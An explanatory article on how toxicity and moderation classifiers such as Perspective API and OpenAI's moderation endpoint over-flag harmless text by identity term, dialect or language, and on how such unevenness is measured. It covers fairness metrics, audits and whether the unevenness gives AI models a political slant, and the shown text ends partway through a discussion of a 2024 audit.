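# Uneven flagging by toxicity and moderation classifiers, and whether it gives AI models a political slant

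## What do toxicity and moderation classifiers do, and where are they used in building an AI model?

Toxicity and moderation classifiers are computer models that estimate how harmful text is. News sites and social platforms began using them in the late 2010s, when there were too many comments for human moderators to read. AI developers later applied the same tools to the text their models learn from and to the messages between users and models.

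Since at least 2018, researchers, including some who built these tools, have found that the classifiers are more likely to flag harmless text if it names certain groups or its writer uses certain dialects. Whether that gives an AI model a political slant (a consistent lean towards one side in what it says, or in what it lets users say) depends on which tool a developer uses, at what stage of building the model, and what kind of text the tool gets wrong.

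### From a sentence to a flag

Suppose a member of an online forum posts "I f\*\*\*\*\*g love you man", an example from the documentation of Discourse, which makes forum software. The forum's software sends the text to Perspective API, a free online classifier that Jigsaw, a unit of Google, launched in 2017. The service turns the words into numbers, and a neural network turns those numbers into a score between 0 and 1. *The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) examined a version that represented each word as a long list of coordinates learned from large bodies of text. Certain words or combinations of words then raised the score. Perspective has since moved to a multilingual model named Charformer, according to Jigsaw's *Research* page.

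The network learned its associations from examples that annotators had labelled. For the main toxicity score, at least ten crowd workers rated each comment on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic", without seeing the conversation around it, and Jigsaw merged their ratings into a single label. VentureBeat, in *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI*, explains that if seven out of ten people rate a comment as toxic, a model might predict a 70% likelihood that any one person will find it toxic. The score therefore reflects how many readers would find a comment toxic, not how severe it is, so a mild insult that everyone recognises can score higher than a veiled threat.

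In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out that a Perspective score of 0.8 does not mean that eight readers in ten would object, because Jigsaw normalised the scores against a dataset in which half the texts were toxic, a mix unlike any real comment section. When Perspective rated content 90% likely to be toxic, only 50% of the participants in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* agreed.

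The site, not Jigsaw, sets the threshold, which is the score above which a text counts as flagged. With Discourse's default thresholds, Perspective's standard toxicity model flags the affectionate post above, but its "severe toxicity" model, which Jigsaw built to react only to extreme cases, does not. The site also decides what happens to flagged text. Coral Project's *Toxic Comments* describes a commenting system with a default threshold of 0.8. A commenter whose text scores higher gets a warning and a chance to rewrite it. If the new version still scores too high, the system holds it for a human moderator.

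Researchers have often used a threshold of 0.7 instead, and Hartmann and colleagues complain that many papers never report theirs. A comment that scores 0.75 would count as toxic in a study that uses 0.7 but would appear on a Coral site without being flagged. Lowering the threshold flags more harmless text (over-flagging), while raising it lets more harmful text through (under-flagging).

### Four kinds of tool

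The simplest tool is a blocklist, which gives no score and removes any text containing a word on the list. It takes very little computation to run, even over very large collections, but a list that includes the swear word above removes the affectionate post along with real abuse, and it misses insults made up of ordinary words. Rieder and Skop quote a statement from an earlier survey of the field that basic word filters "do not provide a sufficient remedy", which is why the industry moved to machine learning.

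Perspective was for years the best-known toxicity classifier. It scores text for toxicity and for other attributes such as insult, profanity, threat and identity attack. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* lists 18 supported languages.

A moderation endpoint is also an online service, but its provider sorts harm into the categories of a written policy. OpenAI offers the most prominent one, free of charge, under the name omni-moderation-latest. It has 13 categories:

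- harassment, and harassment with threats
- hate, and hate with threats
- illicit advice, and illicit advice involving violence or weapons
- self-harm, the intent to self-harm, and instructions for it
- sexual content, and sexual content involving minors
- violence, and graphic violence

The endpoint returns a score and a yes-or-no verdict for each category, plus one overall flag. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2 June 2026) still describes the September 2024 version of the underlying model. The model's accuracy varies by category. OpenAI measures it by the area under the precision-recall curve, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of harmful text the model catches. A perfect score is 1. The model scores 0.950 for sexual content, 0.832 for harassment, 0.790 for hate and 0.637 for threatening harassment. OpenAI also says the model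 may be biased towards certain demographic attributes.

Guard models are language models trained to label prompts or answers safe or unsafe. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) credits Llama Guard, which Meta released in 2023, with establishing the pattern, in which the developer places a list of hazards in the model's input and the model returns "safe" or "unsafe" with the categories violated. Google's ShieldGemma, Granite Guardian and WildGuard follow the same design. Newer families include Qwen3Guard and YuFeng-XGuard, both from Alibaba. Qwen3Guard was trained on 1.19 million labelled prompts and responses, according to *TRACE* (2026), and YuFeng-XGuard accepts risk categories that the user defines. One company fixed the meaning of "toxic" for everyone who used Perspective, but when a guard model accepts a custom policy, much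 of that decision passes to whoever writes the policy. This matters for any claim about political slant, because two developers may get different results from the same model.

### Perspective's definition and its reach

Jigsaw's public definition of a toxic comment requires it to be both "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and "likely to make someone leave a discussion". The instructions to the crowd workers were looser, since either condition was enough. Rieder and Skop record that the instructions described a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comment "or otherwise somewhat likely" to make a user leave or give up on sharing a view.

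The wording matters because a rater following the instructions could mark a friendly post as toxic just for its swearing, or a calmly worded opinion as toxic because it would drive some readers away. The second case leaves room for raters to judge the viewpoint itself, though the wording does not show that they did. Hartmann and colleagues separately question whether toxicity makes people leave, citing an experiment in which removing toxic posts from social media feeds reduced the time people spent there.

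Perspective's definition of toxicity was widely adopted. Jigsaw (2021) announced that Perspective was processing 500 million requests a day, and the New York Times and Vox Media were among the publishers that built it into their comment systems. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study the service. Of these, 83 used it as a baseline for comparing other classifiers, 61 to evaluate language models, 50 to measure online discourse, and 29 to filter training data. The other 18 critiqued the service.

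Companies need not publish their data pipelines, so these counts of papers do not show how many commercial models were trained on text filtered by Perspective. The division by use is also somewhat uncertain. One author assigned the labels by hand, and a language model used as a cross-check gave the same type of use in about 80% of cases. The team rechecked the papers where the two differed.

Jigsaw is closing Perspective, and the last day of service is 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw cites lower demand for a standalone tool of this kind and is not offering direct help with migration. Hartmann and colleagues consider three kinds of replacement. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on datasets that Jigsaw released for public competitions, so it reflects Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. Relying on OpenAI's endpoint would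 again make the field dependent on one company, which may change the model without changing its name. Guard models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma let developers write the definition themselves, but few people keep track of which wording produced which result.

Perspective's influence will outlast the service, because any model trained on a corpus it filtered is trained without the text it removed. Hartmann and colleagues have published its scores for 5.9 million text snippets so that others can keep studying its errors.

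### Where a classifier acts on an AI model

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. Before this stage, a developer can score the texts with a toxicity classifier and remove any that exceed a threshold. Hartmann and colleagues report that Google and DeepMind have done this with Perspective, and that Cohere has used a related method. Inspecting the model's answers cannot directly reveal which texts were removed, because the filtering happens before the model exists. Experiments are needed to determine what the filtering removes and whether it changes a model's politics.

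Next, in fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on a much smaller set of examples, often questions paired with good answers, to shape how it responds. A classifier can remove examples from this set too, and each one wrongly removed is likely to matter more because the set is smaller. Researchers have also used Perspective's scores as training labels, notably in DExperts, a method that steers a model's wording away from toxic text.

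Once a model is in use, a classifier can screen prompts and answers. OpenAI lets developers receive moderation scores for both the user's prompt and the model's reply in the same response as the reply. The model generates its reply as usual, and the developer's application decides whether to show it. OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as signals, not as automatic blocking decisions, and warns that even a refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses harmful content. This screening doesn't change the model, so if it blocks one group of users more often than another, the slant is in the product around the model, and a test of the model alone would miss it.

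Researchers also use classifiers to evaluate finished models. In RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used benchmark, they give a model the opening of a text and have Perspective score the continuation. HELM, a large suite of tests for comparing language models, also used Perspective to measure toxicity. The scores can change when Perspective is updated. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study that rescored the RealToxicityPrompts openings with a later version, which moved about 10,000 from toxic to non-toxic and 232 the other way. Rescoring also changed the ranking of the 37 models in HELM's toxicity test.

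Hartmann and colleagues are most worried about developers who use the same classifier to filter training text and to evaluate the finished model. If Perspective wrongly removes a dialect from the training text and is then used to grade the model, the model may score well because it seldom produces that dialect. The reasoning is sound, but the size of the effect is unknown. The researchers say their argument rests on qualitative evidence and a literature survey, and that they did not train models to measure the effect.

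### Four kinds of unevenness, and which of them are political

People who call these filters biased may have different faults in mind. One is that a classifier gives a higher score to a sentence in African American English, a rule-governed variety of English spoken by many Black Americans, than to a sentence with the same meaning in another dialect. Another fault involves identity terms, the words that name social groups. In its own early tests, Jigsaw found that "I am a gay man" scored as toxic.

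A classifier is uneven by target if its score for the same insult depends on the group being insulted. Testers check for this by changing only the group in an insult and comparing the scores. It is uneven by viewpoint if it flags one side of a contested question, such as abortion or gun control, more often than the other when both sides use equally civil language.

Only uneven flagging by viewpoint is political by definition, because the texts being compared differ in political position. Uneven flagging by target is political when the targeted groups are political, as with Republicans and Democrats. It is arguably political when the comparison is between men and women or between white and Black people, because the parties disagree about whether such insults are equally serious. Dialect and identity terms are different, because a person who writes in African American English or mentions being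 gay has not taken a position on anything. Over-flagging that person is unfair whatever its political effect, but showing a political slant requires more evidence, for example that the removed text leaned one way and that removing it shifted the model's answers.

Some unevenness by target comes from written policy. OpenAI's "hate" category covers race, gender, ethnicity, religion, nationality, sexual orientation, disability status and caste, but not political affiliation. Attacks on groups outside the list, such as chess players (OpenAI's own example), count as harassment. An insult about Muslims therefore falls under hate, while the same insult about Republicans falls under harassment. Either category can raise the overall flag, so the two insults may still be treated the same. A developer who acts on the hate category alone would treat them differently, but insults about Republicans and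 Democrats would pass equally, since the policy's wording favours neither party.

Arguments about immigration or transgender athletes are hard to make without identity terms, while arguments about tax rates rarely need them. A classifier that reacts to these terms may flag both sides of the immigration debate more than either side of the tax debate, which would be unevenness by topic. A test for political lean has to compare opposing positions on the same question.

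## How can one tell whether a classifier treats groups unevenly?

A classifier can have high overall accuracy and still make far more mistakes about one group than about another. According to Google's *Pinpointing the Bias*, Perspective performed well on its test data when Jigsaw first evaluated it, but users then discovered that it over-flagged identity terms. To find such a fault, a tester has to count the mistakes for each group separately and distinguish between two kinds of mistake.

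### Error rates for each group

The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that the classifier flags. The false negative rate is the share of hateful texts that it does not flag. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are hateful.

A single accuracy figure combines two kinds of mistake: flagging harmless text and missing harmful text. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested general-purpose language models as moderators on texts from seven benchmarks. About half the texts were harmful. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless texts, while OLMo-2-7B missed 54% of the harmful ones. Their accuracy scores, 54% and 68%, show that both are weak moderators but not that they fail in opposite directions.

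The same thing can happen between groups within one classifier. Here is an invented example, in which a classifier reads sentences about two groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless sentences | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Harmless sentences flagged | 120 | 40 |
| Hateful sentences | 200 | 100 |
| Hateful sentences flagged | 160 | 50 |
| False positive rate | 12% | 4% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 50% |
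| Precision | 57% | 56% |

A harmless sentence about group A is three times as likely to be flagged as a harmless sentence about group B. But the classifier also protects group A better, because it misses only one in five hateful sentences about group A and half of those about group B. Whether group A is worse off overall depends on how harmful one thinks a wrongly flagged sentence is compared with a hateful one that the classifier misses.

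Precision, the share of flagged sentences that are hateful, is almost the same for both groups. Of the flagged sentences, 160 of 280 about group A are hateful, as are 50 of 90 about group B. A moderator who reviews only flagged sentences would therefore have no reason to suspect uneven treatment. Overall accuracy is also misleading, because it is 87% for group A and 92% for group B, which makes group B look better served even though the classifier misses half the hate against it.

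Precision also depends on the share of hateful text the tester includes. If half the sentences about group A were hateful and the error rates stayed the same, precision would rise from 57% to 87%. Precision on a balanced benchmark is therefore a poor guide to precision on a website, where most comments are harmless.

Small samples also make error rates imprecise. With only 100 hateful sentences about group B, the false negative rate of 50% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way.

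### Why the measures cannot all be equal

In general, no developer can make all three rates equal for every group. The proof came out of a dispute over COMPAS, a tool used in American courts to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica reported that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe, COMPAS's developer, replied that a high-risk rating was equally likely to be correct for either group. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both claims were true, and that the property Northpointe cited made some imbalance in the error rates unavoidable.

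Her argument rests on one equation. Let p be the base rate, which here means the share of the text about a group that is hateful. Then:

False positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × (1 − false negative rate)

The first term is the ratio of hateful to harmless text, the second is the number of false alarms for each correct flag, and the third is the share of hateful text that the classifier catches. In the example, their product is 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.8, or 12%, for group A and 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 4%, for group B.

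If the developer now gives group B the same error rates as group A, the classifier would flag 120 harmless sentences about group B and catch 80 hateful ones, so its precision for that group would drop to 40%. If the developer instead matches group B's precision and false negative rate to group A's, the false positive rate for group B would be 6%, half of group A's. If the base rates differ and the classifier flags some harmless text, at least one of the three measures must also differ between the groups.

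Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores before anyone sets a threshold. They considered three conditions. The first is that the score is calibrated in each group, so about 70% of cases scored at 0.7 are positive whichever group they come from. The second is that harmless cases get the same average score in both groups, and the third is that harmful cases do too. All three conditions can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates, and the conflict remains even if the conditions only have to hold approximately.

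In toxicity data, base rates differ widely between groups. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) used 1.8 million online comments that crowd workers had labeled for Jigsaw. The workers rated 8% of all the comments toxic, compared with 15% of those that mentioned men and 28% of those that mentioned gay people.

So a gap in false positive rates on real comments does not prove that a classifier reacts to a group's name. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) works through a calibrated score for two groups with base rates of 50% and 30%. With the same threshold for both groups, the false positive rates are 26.7% and 9.3%, and the false negative rates are 28.2% and 52.6%. Precision differs much less, at 73.1% and 68.5%. This is the same pattern as in the invented example, even though the score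 means the same thing for both groups.

Forcing groups' false positive rates to match can also make a classifier worse. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) took risk scores for defendants and deliberately made the scores for black defendants less accurate. Black defendants' false positive rate fell to that of white defendants only when the degraded scores were barely better than random.

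Although the mathematics rules out equality on all the measures, it doesn't justify gaps of any size. In the example, the different base rates alone would justify a ratio of two to one, but the classifier's ratio is three to one. The mathematics also doesn't establish that a particular classifier has achieved equality on any measure, so a developer who defends uneven error rates by pointing to calibration has to show that the scores are calibrated. That would be hard for Perspective, since Jigsaw normalised its scores to an artificial half-toxic dataset.

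### Changing only the group's name

A template test controls for base rates. The tester writes a sentence with a blank, such as "My neighbour is ___", fills the blank with one group name after another, and compares the scores. The rest of the sentence stays the same, and every group appears in the same number of harmless and hateful sentences, so different base rates can't explain a difference in scores. The researcher David Rozado used this method to compare how OpenAI's moderation endpoint treats the same insult about different groups.

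*Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2018), a paper by researchers at Jigsaw, introduced the best-known set of this kind. It has about 77,000 sentences, made by inserting 50 identity terms into templates, and half the sentences for each term are toxic.

Real comments are rarely like these test sentences, which are short and clearly either toxic or harmless. Many real mistakes happen with sarcasm, quotation or half-hostile argument. The tester also has to think of the words in advance. For example, a list of identity terms won't catch a comment that refers to gay people only through the phrase "same-sex marriage".

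The result can also depend on how the tester phrases the templates. Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, reworded templates from earlier studies without changing their meaning. The measured bias fell by as much as 81% or rose by as much as 162%. Those extremes come from other language tasks (judging whether one sentence follows from another, and filling in a missing word), so we can't infer from them how much the measured bias of a toxicity classifier would change. They are still a good reason to distrust a ranking of groups based on a handful of sentences.

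A possible compromise is to start from more varied text and swap only the names. *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases* (2019) did this with people's names in four genres of English, and found that toxicity models had learned associations with the names of well-known people. This method keeps more of the variety of real writing, but a swap can change what a sentence means, as when "the first black president" becomes "the first white president".

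The alternative is to use real comments with human labels, as Borkan and colleagues did. Crowd workers marked which groups were mentioned in 450,000 of the comments, so the test could include indirect references. But in real comments, the group mentioned can be correlated with the topic. Comments that mention Muslims may discuss terrorism more often than comments that mention Buddhists do. A classifier that reacts to the word "bomb" would then have a higher false positive rate for comments that mention Muslims, even if it didn't react to the word "Muslim". The effect on the people whose comments are flagged is the same, but a developer needs to know which word is responsible to fix the fault. The test also assumes that the human labels are right. If the labellers were too quick to call some group's comments toxic, a classifier that made the same mistakes would be scored as correct.

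### Comparing scores without a threshold

Every error rate depends on the threshold, and users of a classifier choose different thresholds. Borkan and colleagues therefore proposed measures based on the scores themselves. These measures start from the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that a randomly chosen toxic text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 1 means the classifier scores every toxic text above every harmless one, and random scores would give an AUC of 0.5.

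To apply this to a group, call the texts that mention it g and all the other texts, the background, b. A minus sign marks harmless texts and a plus sign marks toxic ones. The three measures are:

- Subgroup AUC = P(score of g− < score of g+)
- BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) = P(score of g− < score of b+)
- BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) = P(score of b− < score of g+)

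A low subgroup AUC means that the classifier is bad at distinguishing harmless from toxic text about the group. A low BPSN AUC means that harmless text about the group often scores higher than toxic text about anything else, so false positives will occur at many thresholds. A low BNSP AUC means that false negatives are likely.

On the template sentences, the first version of Perspective had a subgroup AUC of 0.98 for "homosexual", which means it almost always scored a toxic sentence containing the word higher than a harmless one containing it. But its BPSN AUC for the word was only 0.43, so a harmless sentence containing "homosexual" scored higher than a toxic sentence without the word more often than not. A tester who looked only at sentences containing the word would have missed this problem. By the sixth version, after Jigsaw had tried to correct it, the BPSN AUC was 0.91.

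On real comments, the AUCs were generally lower and varied more between groups than on the templates. The templates had shown almost no wrongly ordered pairs for the word "black", but on real comments black people were among the groups whose harmless mentions the classifier shifted furthest towards toxicity. The correction had also worked mainly on comments under 100 characters. For comments of all lengths, the two versions differed much less.

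AUCs only register a shift in scores if it is big enough to put harmless text above toxic text. For smaller shifts Borkan and colleagues added the average equality gap, which compares like with like:

Average equality gap = ½ − P(score of b > score of g)

The tester calculates this measure once for harmless texts and once for toxic ones. It runs from −0.5 to 0.5, and a positive value means that texts about the group tend to score higher than the background. For harmless template sentences containing "gay", the measure barely changed between the two versions of Perspective, from 0.48 to 0.47. In the later version, a harmless sentence with "gay" still scored higher than a harmless background sentence about 97 times in 100, even though the BPSN AUC for the word had risen from 0.57 to 0.84.

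Whether a shift like that does any harm depends on where the scores lie relative to the threshold. If harmless sentences average 0.30 for one group and 0.20 for another, and none goes above 0.4, a site with a threshold of 0.7 will flag none of them. Average scores alone don't show how much harmless text reaches the threshold. Even when two groups have equal averages, one group's scores may be more spread out, so that more of its harmless text is flagged. Borkan and colleagues simulated a difference in spread that left harmless and toxic text separate, and none of their five measures detected it. Measuring how a particular site or data filter affects a group therefore requires the error rates at the threshold it uses. Setting different thresholds for different groups is a possible remedy, but it has its own drawbacks.

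The measures can mislead. Jigsaw's earlier measure, pinned AUC, pooled texts about a group with an equal number drawn from the whole test set and calculated a single AUC. In *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019), the same team deleted half the harmless sentences containing "gay" from the template set. Perspective's pinned AUC for the word rose from 0.87 to 0.91, which looked like an improvement although the classifier had not changed. The newer AUCs avoid this because each compares one kind of harmless text with one kind of toxic text, however many there are of each.

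### Why results go out of date

An audit describes a classifier only as it was when tested, and Perspective kept changing. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) compared Perspective's 2020 scores for RealToxicityPrompts with new scores from February 2023. The number of prompts scoring above 0.5 fell from 21,744 to 11,676. The paper reports this as a 49% reduction, although those counts give 46%.

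Some of the changes were corrections. The score for a sentence about Semen Padang Football Club, an Indonesian team, fell from 0.87 to 0.01, presumably because the old version had treated "Semen" as the English word. The largest increases seemed to be for text containing slurs that the old version had not flagged.

Openings containing the words "black" and "white" were prominent among those that stopped counting as toxic. A 2020 audit of identity terms might therefore have produced different results if repeated in 2023. But the researchers did not calculate error rates by group, so we can't tell from their results whether the gaps between groups narrowed.

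HELM scored each model's output around the time the model was added, so its toxicity ranking mixed scores from different versions of Perspective. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same outputs in April 2023, less than six months after HELM began, the main toxicity figure changed for 13 of the 37 models, and 24 models changed rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th to 23rd, where first place is the least toxic.

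Users had little chance of noticing when Jigsaw updated its classifier. Jigsaw announced some updates in an online group but said it could not announce all of them, and it gave no access to earlier versions. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that researchers publish the date of every score, and that benchmark maintainers keep a fixed set of texts to rescore whenever they add a model. If the scores for those texts have changed, the older models need rescoring too.

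That advice works only while the service is running, and nobody will be able to try a new template on Perspective once it closes. With an open guard model, researchers can run the same weights again years later, provided someone has kept the accompanying policy text.

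## Why is harmless text flagged for the group it names or the dialect it is written in?

Classifiers mostly learn to over-flag harmless text in one of two ways. The comments a developer collects may mention a group mainly in attacks, so the classifier learns to treat the group's name as a sign of toxicity, even if annotators labelled every comment correctly. Or annotators may mislabel harmless comments as offensive because they are written in a dialect the annotators don't speak. Borkan and colleagues add that the makeup of a site's users and the way developers choose which comments to label may also matter.

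### Words that appear mostly in attacks

Complaints about Perspective began the year it launched. The AI Incident Database's *Google Perspective API* page dates the problem to 27 February 2017 and records that the tool seemed to give higher toxicity scores to text about women and minority groups. Slides published by Data Council, which runs conferences for data engineers, list toxicity scores for three harmless sentences: 0.82 for an announcement of a gay and lesbian film festival, 0.52 for a statement that being transgender has nothing to do with sexual orientation, and 0.46 for a definition of a Muslim as a follower of Islam. A site with a threshold of 0.7 would have flagged only the festival announcement.

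Dixon and colleagues found the cause in their training data, 127,820 comments from the pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but in only 0.5% of all comments. In a test sample of the same data, 9.6% of the comments were toxic. Together these figures imply that about 640 comments contained "gay" and that about 370 of them, or 58%, were toxic. The same calculation gives very different results for other terms:

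| Term | Share of toxic comments containing it | Share of all comments containing it | Implied share of its comments that are toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.50% | 58% |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.80% | 0.20% | 38% |
| lesbian | 0.10% | 0.04% | 24% |
| muslim | 0.20% | 0.10% | 19% |
| white | 0.90% | 0.70% | 12% |
| black | 0.70% | 0.60% | 11% |
| atheist | 0.09% | 0.10% | 9% |
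| bisexual | 0.01% | 0.03% | 3% |

The last column is approximate, because it relies on rounded shares and some of the terms are rare.

During training, the network adjusts its weights to reduce the error between its scores and the labels. If more than half of the comments containing "gay" are toxic, compared with about one in ten overall, the network can reduce its error by raising the score whenever the word appears. To do better, it would have to learn how the surrounding words change the meaning, for example that "I am a" usually introduces a self-description. Dixon and colleagues say that networks like theirs can learn such distinctions, but only if the data contain enough harmless examples to penalise the cruder rule. The whole collection had about 270 harmless comments containing "gay". Toxic comments also tended to be short, so "I am a gay man" resembled them in length as well as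 vocabulary.

All of this can happen without prejudiced annotators. Google reports that Jigsaw audited the labels and found them correct, because most of the comments containing terms for race, religion and gender were toxic. In the table, that is true of comments containing "gay" but not of those containing "black" or "muslim", so Google may have been describing a different set of training comments.

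The best evidence that the imbalance causes the fault comes from an experiment by Dixon and colleagues. Adding harmless text that contained the over-represented terms made the classifier rank template sentences more accurately, but adding the same number of randomly chosen Wikipedia passages did not.

If the imbalance were the only cause, over-flagging would depend on how people use each word in the training data, not on whether the word names a minority. A classifier trained on these comments should raise its score a lot for "gay" and hardly at all for "bisexual" or "atheist". The tests on real comments only partly fit this explanation, because Perspective also scored harmless mentions of black people too highly, although "black" is barely over-represented in the table. Perspective's later training data may have been more imbalanced, or comments that mention black people may contain other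 words that raise the score.

### Labels from annotators who can't see the speaker

A classifier can also over-flag a dialect in text that names no group. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, studied two collections of tweets that crowd workers had labelled for earlier research. One, the HateBase set, was compiled by starting from 1,000 terms in HateBase, an online database of hate speech. Of the set's 24,783 tweets, 19,190 are labelled "offensive" and 1,430 "hate speech". The other, the Founta set (named after its first compiler), has about 100,000 tweets labelled "hateful", "abusive", "spam" or "none".

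Twitter accounts don't usually state the owner's race, so Sap and colleagues estimated the dialect of each tweet from its words. They used an existing model, built from 60 million geolocated tweets and US census data, that gives the probability that a tweet is in African American English. This probability correlated with annotators' labels for rude language, at 0.42 for "offensive" in the HateBase set and 0.35 for "abusive" in the Founta set. It correlated much more weakly with their labels for attacks on a group, at −0.06 for "hate speech" in the HateBase set and 0.14 for "hateful" in the Founta set.

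The researchers then trained a classifier on each set and counted its mistakes on tweets it had not seen. They compared African American English with what they call White-aligned English, meaning tweets whose words the dialect model associates with white users. Among tweets that annotators had not labelled offensive, the classifier trained on the HateBase set wrongly marked 46.3% of those in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of the White-aligned ones. With the Founta set, the corresponding rates for "abusive" were 26.0% and 4.5%. The opposite mistake was more common for White-aligned tweets. In the HateBase set, the classifier failed to flag 7.9% of the White-aligned tweets that annotators had labelled offensive or hateful, but only 1.1% of those in African American English.

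The unevenness also appeared in tweets from other sources. In a collection of 56 million tweets, the HateBase classifier gave those in African American English an average 38.7% probability of being "offensive", compared with 18.5% for those in White-aligned English. Sap and colleagues also used 5.4 million tweets by survey participants who had reported their own race, so they didn't have to guess race from dialect. The averages were 20.0% for African American authors and 13.5% for white authors. A smaller gap makes sense, since many African Americans write in the dialect only sometimes or not at all.

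Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five sets of labelled tweets. The classifiers from all five sets predicted abuse at substantially higher rates for tweets in African American English than for those in Standard American English, so the fault was not limited to one set of labels or one team of crowd workers.

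Perspective made similar mistakes. Sap and colleagues tested it on phrases that a linguist had documented as inoffensive to speakers of African American English, and on their equivalents in general American English. "I saw him yesterday" scored 6%, but "I saw his ass yesterday" scored 95%. "What's up, bro!" scored 7%, while a greeting that used a form of the n-word in place of "bro" scored 90%. The researchers chose these two pairs as illustrations, so they don't show the typical difference.

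Sap told Fortune that the original annotators "just didn't know the context". He and his colleagues found that other crowd workers rated African American English tweets as offensive to someone 42.5% of the time, but 33.1% of the time when told the tweets' likely dialect. Since the text was the same, the lack of information about the speaker must account for some of the original labels. Annotators' political beliefs may account for others. Three-quarters of the workers were white, so the experiment can't establish how speakers of the dialect would have rated the tweets.

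Jigsaw accepted much of the criticism. Its chief operating officer, Dan Keyserling, said that the company was working with the researchers and that "context really matters" (Vanian, 2019, *Google's Hate Speech Detection A.I. Has a Racial Bias Problem*). He did not say who labelled Perspective's training data, or whether Jigsaw would start telling annotators about the speaker.

### Why German text scores higher

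Some unevenness has no known cause. In *Toxic Bias*, Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2025) found that Perspective scores German text as more toxic than the same text in English. They first noticed a difference in about 2.7 million tweets from 11 European countries. The median score was 0.075 for tweets from Austria, Germany and Switzerland and 0.023 for those from the other countries.

To check whether German speakers were simply ruder on Twitter, the researchers machine-translated German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines into English and scored both versions. The median score fell from 0.132 in German to 0.012 in English. Translation made almost no difference to the scores of Italian tweets.

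Both German medians are far below any usual threshold, but the difference matters a great deal for the highest-scoring tweets. At a threshold of 0.7, a site would remove ten times more tweets from a sample of 10,000 in German than in English translation. Across the range of thresholds, the median increase in removals was about 430%.

Nogara and colleagues tested several explanations:

- **Softened translations.** Translation software might leave out swear words. The researchers therefore also started with Italian tweets and translated them into both German and English, with similar results.
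- **Local arguments.** The pattern appeared in data from three German-speaking countries, and also in summaries of Wikipedia articles, which are not conversations at all.
- **Letters such as ä, ö and ü.** German tweets with and without such characters had almost the same median score. Swedish tweets, which use some of the same letters, did not show the pattern, and neither did Wikipedia text in Arabic, Chinese or Japanese.
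- **Particular words.** The German word "die" (meaning "the") might look like a threat to a model that had learned from English. But tweets without "die" and other suspect words showed the same pattern.

The scores suggest a technical fault. In other languages they formed a smooth curve, but in German a few values kept recurring, identical to eight decimal places. The ten most common values made up more than 10% of German scores. A general prejudice against German, learned from comments or annotators, would more likely raise scores while keeping the curve smooth. The researchers could not inspect the model, so they could not find the fault.

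One of their supporting results is a correlation of 0.9 between a tweet's German score and the amount by which it exceeds the English score, from which they conclude that the bias is worse for more toxic tweets. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because most of the English scores were close to zero. The difference is therefore nearly the same as the German score, and the two would be highly correlated whatever the cause.

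A researcher who used Perspective to compare political debate in Germany and Italy could therefore have mistaken a software fault for a difference in civility. Nogara and colleagues cite earlier studies that compared languages this way, including one that found German messages about the QAnon conspiracy theory more toxic than English ones.

### Five commercial services in 2024

By 2024, developers of moderation tools had known about these faults for years. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) checked whether commercial services still had them. From March to August 2024, they sent more than five million queries to Amazon Comprehend, Google's Natural Language API, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator, OpenAI's moderation endpoint and Perspective.

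They used four datasets, each with equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts. One, HateXplain, consists of short posts by real people, and its hate is mostly explicit. Another, ToxiGen, is partly machine-generated and focuses on implicit hate, which demeans a group without slurs or open insults, such as the claim that a person's worth depends on the amount of melanin in their skin.

| Service | HateXplain: harmless text flagged | HateXplain: hate missed | ToxiGen: harmless text flagged | ToxiGen: hate missed |
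|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 44% | 20% | 7% | 52% |
| Google | 77% | 4% | 39% | 36% |
| Microsoft | 61% | 10% | 16% | 64% |
| OpenAI | 41% | 9% | 6% | 33% |
| Perspective | 42% | 21% | 1% | 75% |

Every service flagged at least 40% of the harmless posts in HateXplain. On ToxiGen, every service flagged far less harmless text but missed much more hate. The 33% miss rate the audit reports for OpenAI may be too low, because its reported accuracy of 70.3% on ToxiGen would require a miss rate of about 54% on a balanced dataset.

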